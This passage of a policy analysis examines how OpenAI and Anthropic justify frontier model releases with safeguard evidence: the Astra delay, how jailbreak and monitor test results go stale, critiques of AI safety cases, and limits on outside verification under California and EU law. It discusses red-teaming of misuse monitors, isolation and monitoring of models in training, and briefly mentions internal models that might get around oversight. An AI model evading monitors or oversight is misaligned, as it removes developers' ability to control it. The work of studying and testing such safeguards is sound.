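Both leading developers have held models back because their safeguards weren't ready. In August 2026, when OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical capability in Astra, it told Axios it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview four months earlier, but that decision was about release, not development.

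The delay was partly about misuse and partly about what the models might do by themselves. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had paused certain frontier training, including some for Astra, for two weeks to improve isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) for longer. On 28 August it restarted one that eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes as the largest of its kind that OpenAI had planned.

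OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to "sufficiently minimize" in 25 days. That may have been enough time, because it had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February. But the 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security standards for that level. OpenAI paused only parts of Astra's development. It could argue that the halt applied only after it had confirmed the Critical rating, or that it had specified the safeguards by then. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it announced the rewrite 11 days after it could no longer rule out a Critical rating.

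The delay is decent evidence that OpenAI's process can postpone a release. However, a capability result triggered the delay, so it doesn't show how badly a safeguard would have to perform in a test before OpenAI stopped a release.

Anthropic's later decision comes closer to that, because the company named the safeguard as the reason. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The pause applies only to new models, so Anthropic presumably considers the filters adequate for those already on sale. That would be consistent if the next models are more capable, for the reason given by the formula above. But "improve" is as vague as "sufficiently minimize". Unless Anthropic states how good the filters must be, outsiders can't judge whether it has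 resumed releases too early.

*OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (Otago Daily Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI also scrapped the release of a new model in September. "Safety concerns" can refer to a model's own conduct as well as misuse, so this case is weaker evidence about misuse safeguards than Anthropic's pause.

### How soon does the evidence expire?

An inability result describes one model. It goes out of date when someone finds better prompts or tools, and it provides little evidence about the next model. Evidence for safeguards goes out of date in more ways, because it describes a system that the developer keeps changing and attackers who keep learning.

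Some of OpenAI's evidence was already out of date when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had tested earlier models and adjusted the monitor along the way. It had also updated the policy that defined high-risk and harmful content, so the labels and results followed an earlier version of the policy. The results still have some value, but a reader who uses them to judge the released system has to assume that the changes did not weaken it.

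OpenAI's framework requires a new review after a significant change in how OpenAI deploys a model, such as letting users train it further, if the old Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applies. But OpenAI also expects most deployments to need few new safeguards and little new stress-testing, because it can reuse what it built before. Reuse is efficient, and a well-tested monitor is better than a hasty new one. However, OpenAI risks continuing to treat a jailbreak test from one model as evidence for its successors, even though attackers have had months to study the same monitor.

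Clymer and colleagues propose renewing the evidence by continuing to attack the safeguards after release. AISI points out that the parts of an attack that don't involve AI may also get easier over time, so an argument can weaken even if the model, the monitor and the jailbreaks stay the same.

Scheduled reviews are a poor substitute for continued testing. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI reassesses the model reports it prepares under EU rules at least every six months. If cyber capabilities double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, they grow about 2.4-fold in that time. New jailbreaks can be found even faster, and AISI's testers needed only hours to find them in each round with GPT-5.6 Sol. A six-month interval may suit the description of a company's procedures, but evidence of jailbreak resistance needs a fresh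 test after a few weeks, and a published jailbreak should trigger one immediately.

OpenAI already does some of this. For Astra, it reran the jailbreaks from earlier testing to check that the repairs still held, and it promised a round-the-clock team to respond to new findings. That team can fix jailbreaks that people report, but to find the others, OpenAI has to keep paying people to attack the system.

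### Would a proper safety case help?

A safety case is supposed to connect all this evidence in one argument. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff operate them, and investigations of misalignment incidents. In November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and two reviews, one before a model moves from research to internal use and one before release. The company keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protection against misuse when the public gets access.

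Feakins and colleagues come from safety engineering, and they think AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without enough of the method. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases mostly concern the moment of deployment. A traditional safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers instead train a model first and then argue that it is safe because they couldn't find a problem.

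This describes an inability argument rather well. The safeguard argument does better after release, since monitoring and bans continue as long as people use the model. It does little better before release, because it starts with a model that already has the dangerous skill. A full safety case would also explain why the developer trained the model to that level of skill, whether it could have left out some training material, and who approved the decision. OpenAI's new reviews partly address this, because a model has to pass one before staff can use it.

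Feakins and colleagues also warn about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to approve what a company had already decided to do. They found a small example of weak reasoning in the template by Goemans and colleagues, where the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence supports it. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.3-Codex has a similar fault, since it lists several residual risks without arguing that each is acceptable.

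Feakins and colleagues report that Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The worry is that people who have to argue that a model is safe will look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Feakins and colleagues answer that a good safety case makes people collect evidence about risks throughout development. Both could be right, since a safety case written after the decision is likely to encourage a one-sided search, while one begun before training might lead people to collect evidence about risks as they develop the model.

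Their paper also criticises a proposal to turn safety cases into hard standards, because a safety case should adapt to its setting and change over time. The same objection applies to fixed failure conditions, but a developer can fix a condition for one release and revise it before the next, as long as it does so openly and before it sees the results. Without fixed conditions, a flexible safety case would make it easy to produce the paper safety that they fear.

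AI developers can't copy the whole method, because they have no fixed specification to argue from. They can still adopt its practice of listing hazards early and recording who accepted which risk.

### What can outsiders check?

Outsiders see at most a summary of the Safeguards Report. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise its disclosures to protect safety or intellectual property. Its employees may request a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information.

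Developers have a good reason to keep some safeguard evidence secret. A full report might describe jailbreaks that still work, gaps in the monitor, or the number of flags that leads to a ban, all of which would help an attacker. An inability argument needs much less secrecy, because knowing which tests a model failed doesn't help anyone attack it.

The justification doesn't cover everything developers withhold. An attacker gains little from learning how many hours a red team spent, what result would have blocked the release, how many false applicants got through the vetting, or how long a typical ban takes. Some of those figures might encourage attackers if they were bad, but then outsiders would have an even stronger interest in knowing them.

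Developers can also show the secret parts to outside testers, which provides better evidence than a developer's own tests. OpenAI gave AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to GPT-5.3-Codex. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which outside reviewers grade AI companies, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its varied work with external testers. OpenAI also deserves credit for publishing results that embarrassed it.

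But outside testing on these terms is not an independent check on the deployment decision. OpenAI decides whether a deployment "warrants" third-party stress tests, and the Safety Advisory Group may ask for independent expert opinions but doesn't have to. The testers report which safeguards they broke, and OpenAI decides whether those failures matter. AISI broke the safeguards on three OpenAI models in 2026, and OpenAI released all three after making changes. To judge those decisions, a tester would need to see the whole argument, including the account enforcement data, and know what standard OpenAI applied.

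Lee and colleagues describe a system in which the developer builds the safety case, a government body or accredited third party checks that the evidence is authentic and that the controls still work, and a registry keeps the approved versions so that auditors can trace changes. GovAI lists a September 2026 paper on embedded assessments, which can examine risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices. Account enforcement depends on such systems and practices, and nobody can test it properly through the public product.

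Governments and developers have moved only part of the way towards this. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in the United States and supported two Californian bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledged that AI progress had outpaced several risk management practices. Yet AISI wants to develop best practice with the companies rather than impose requirements, though this work might later inform formal standards.

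Existing law requires some disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which requires them to send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider each model's risks acceptable, so the regulator can see reasoning that the public can't.

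OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its response to both laws, covers its released models and, in some cases, internal models that might get around oversight. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach and that some of its practices go beyond the law. This is accurate in the limited sense that neither law specifies how hard a model must be to jailbreak or how quickly a company must ban an attacker. Both laws let the developer write its own standard for acceptable risk and require it to explain how it met that standard.
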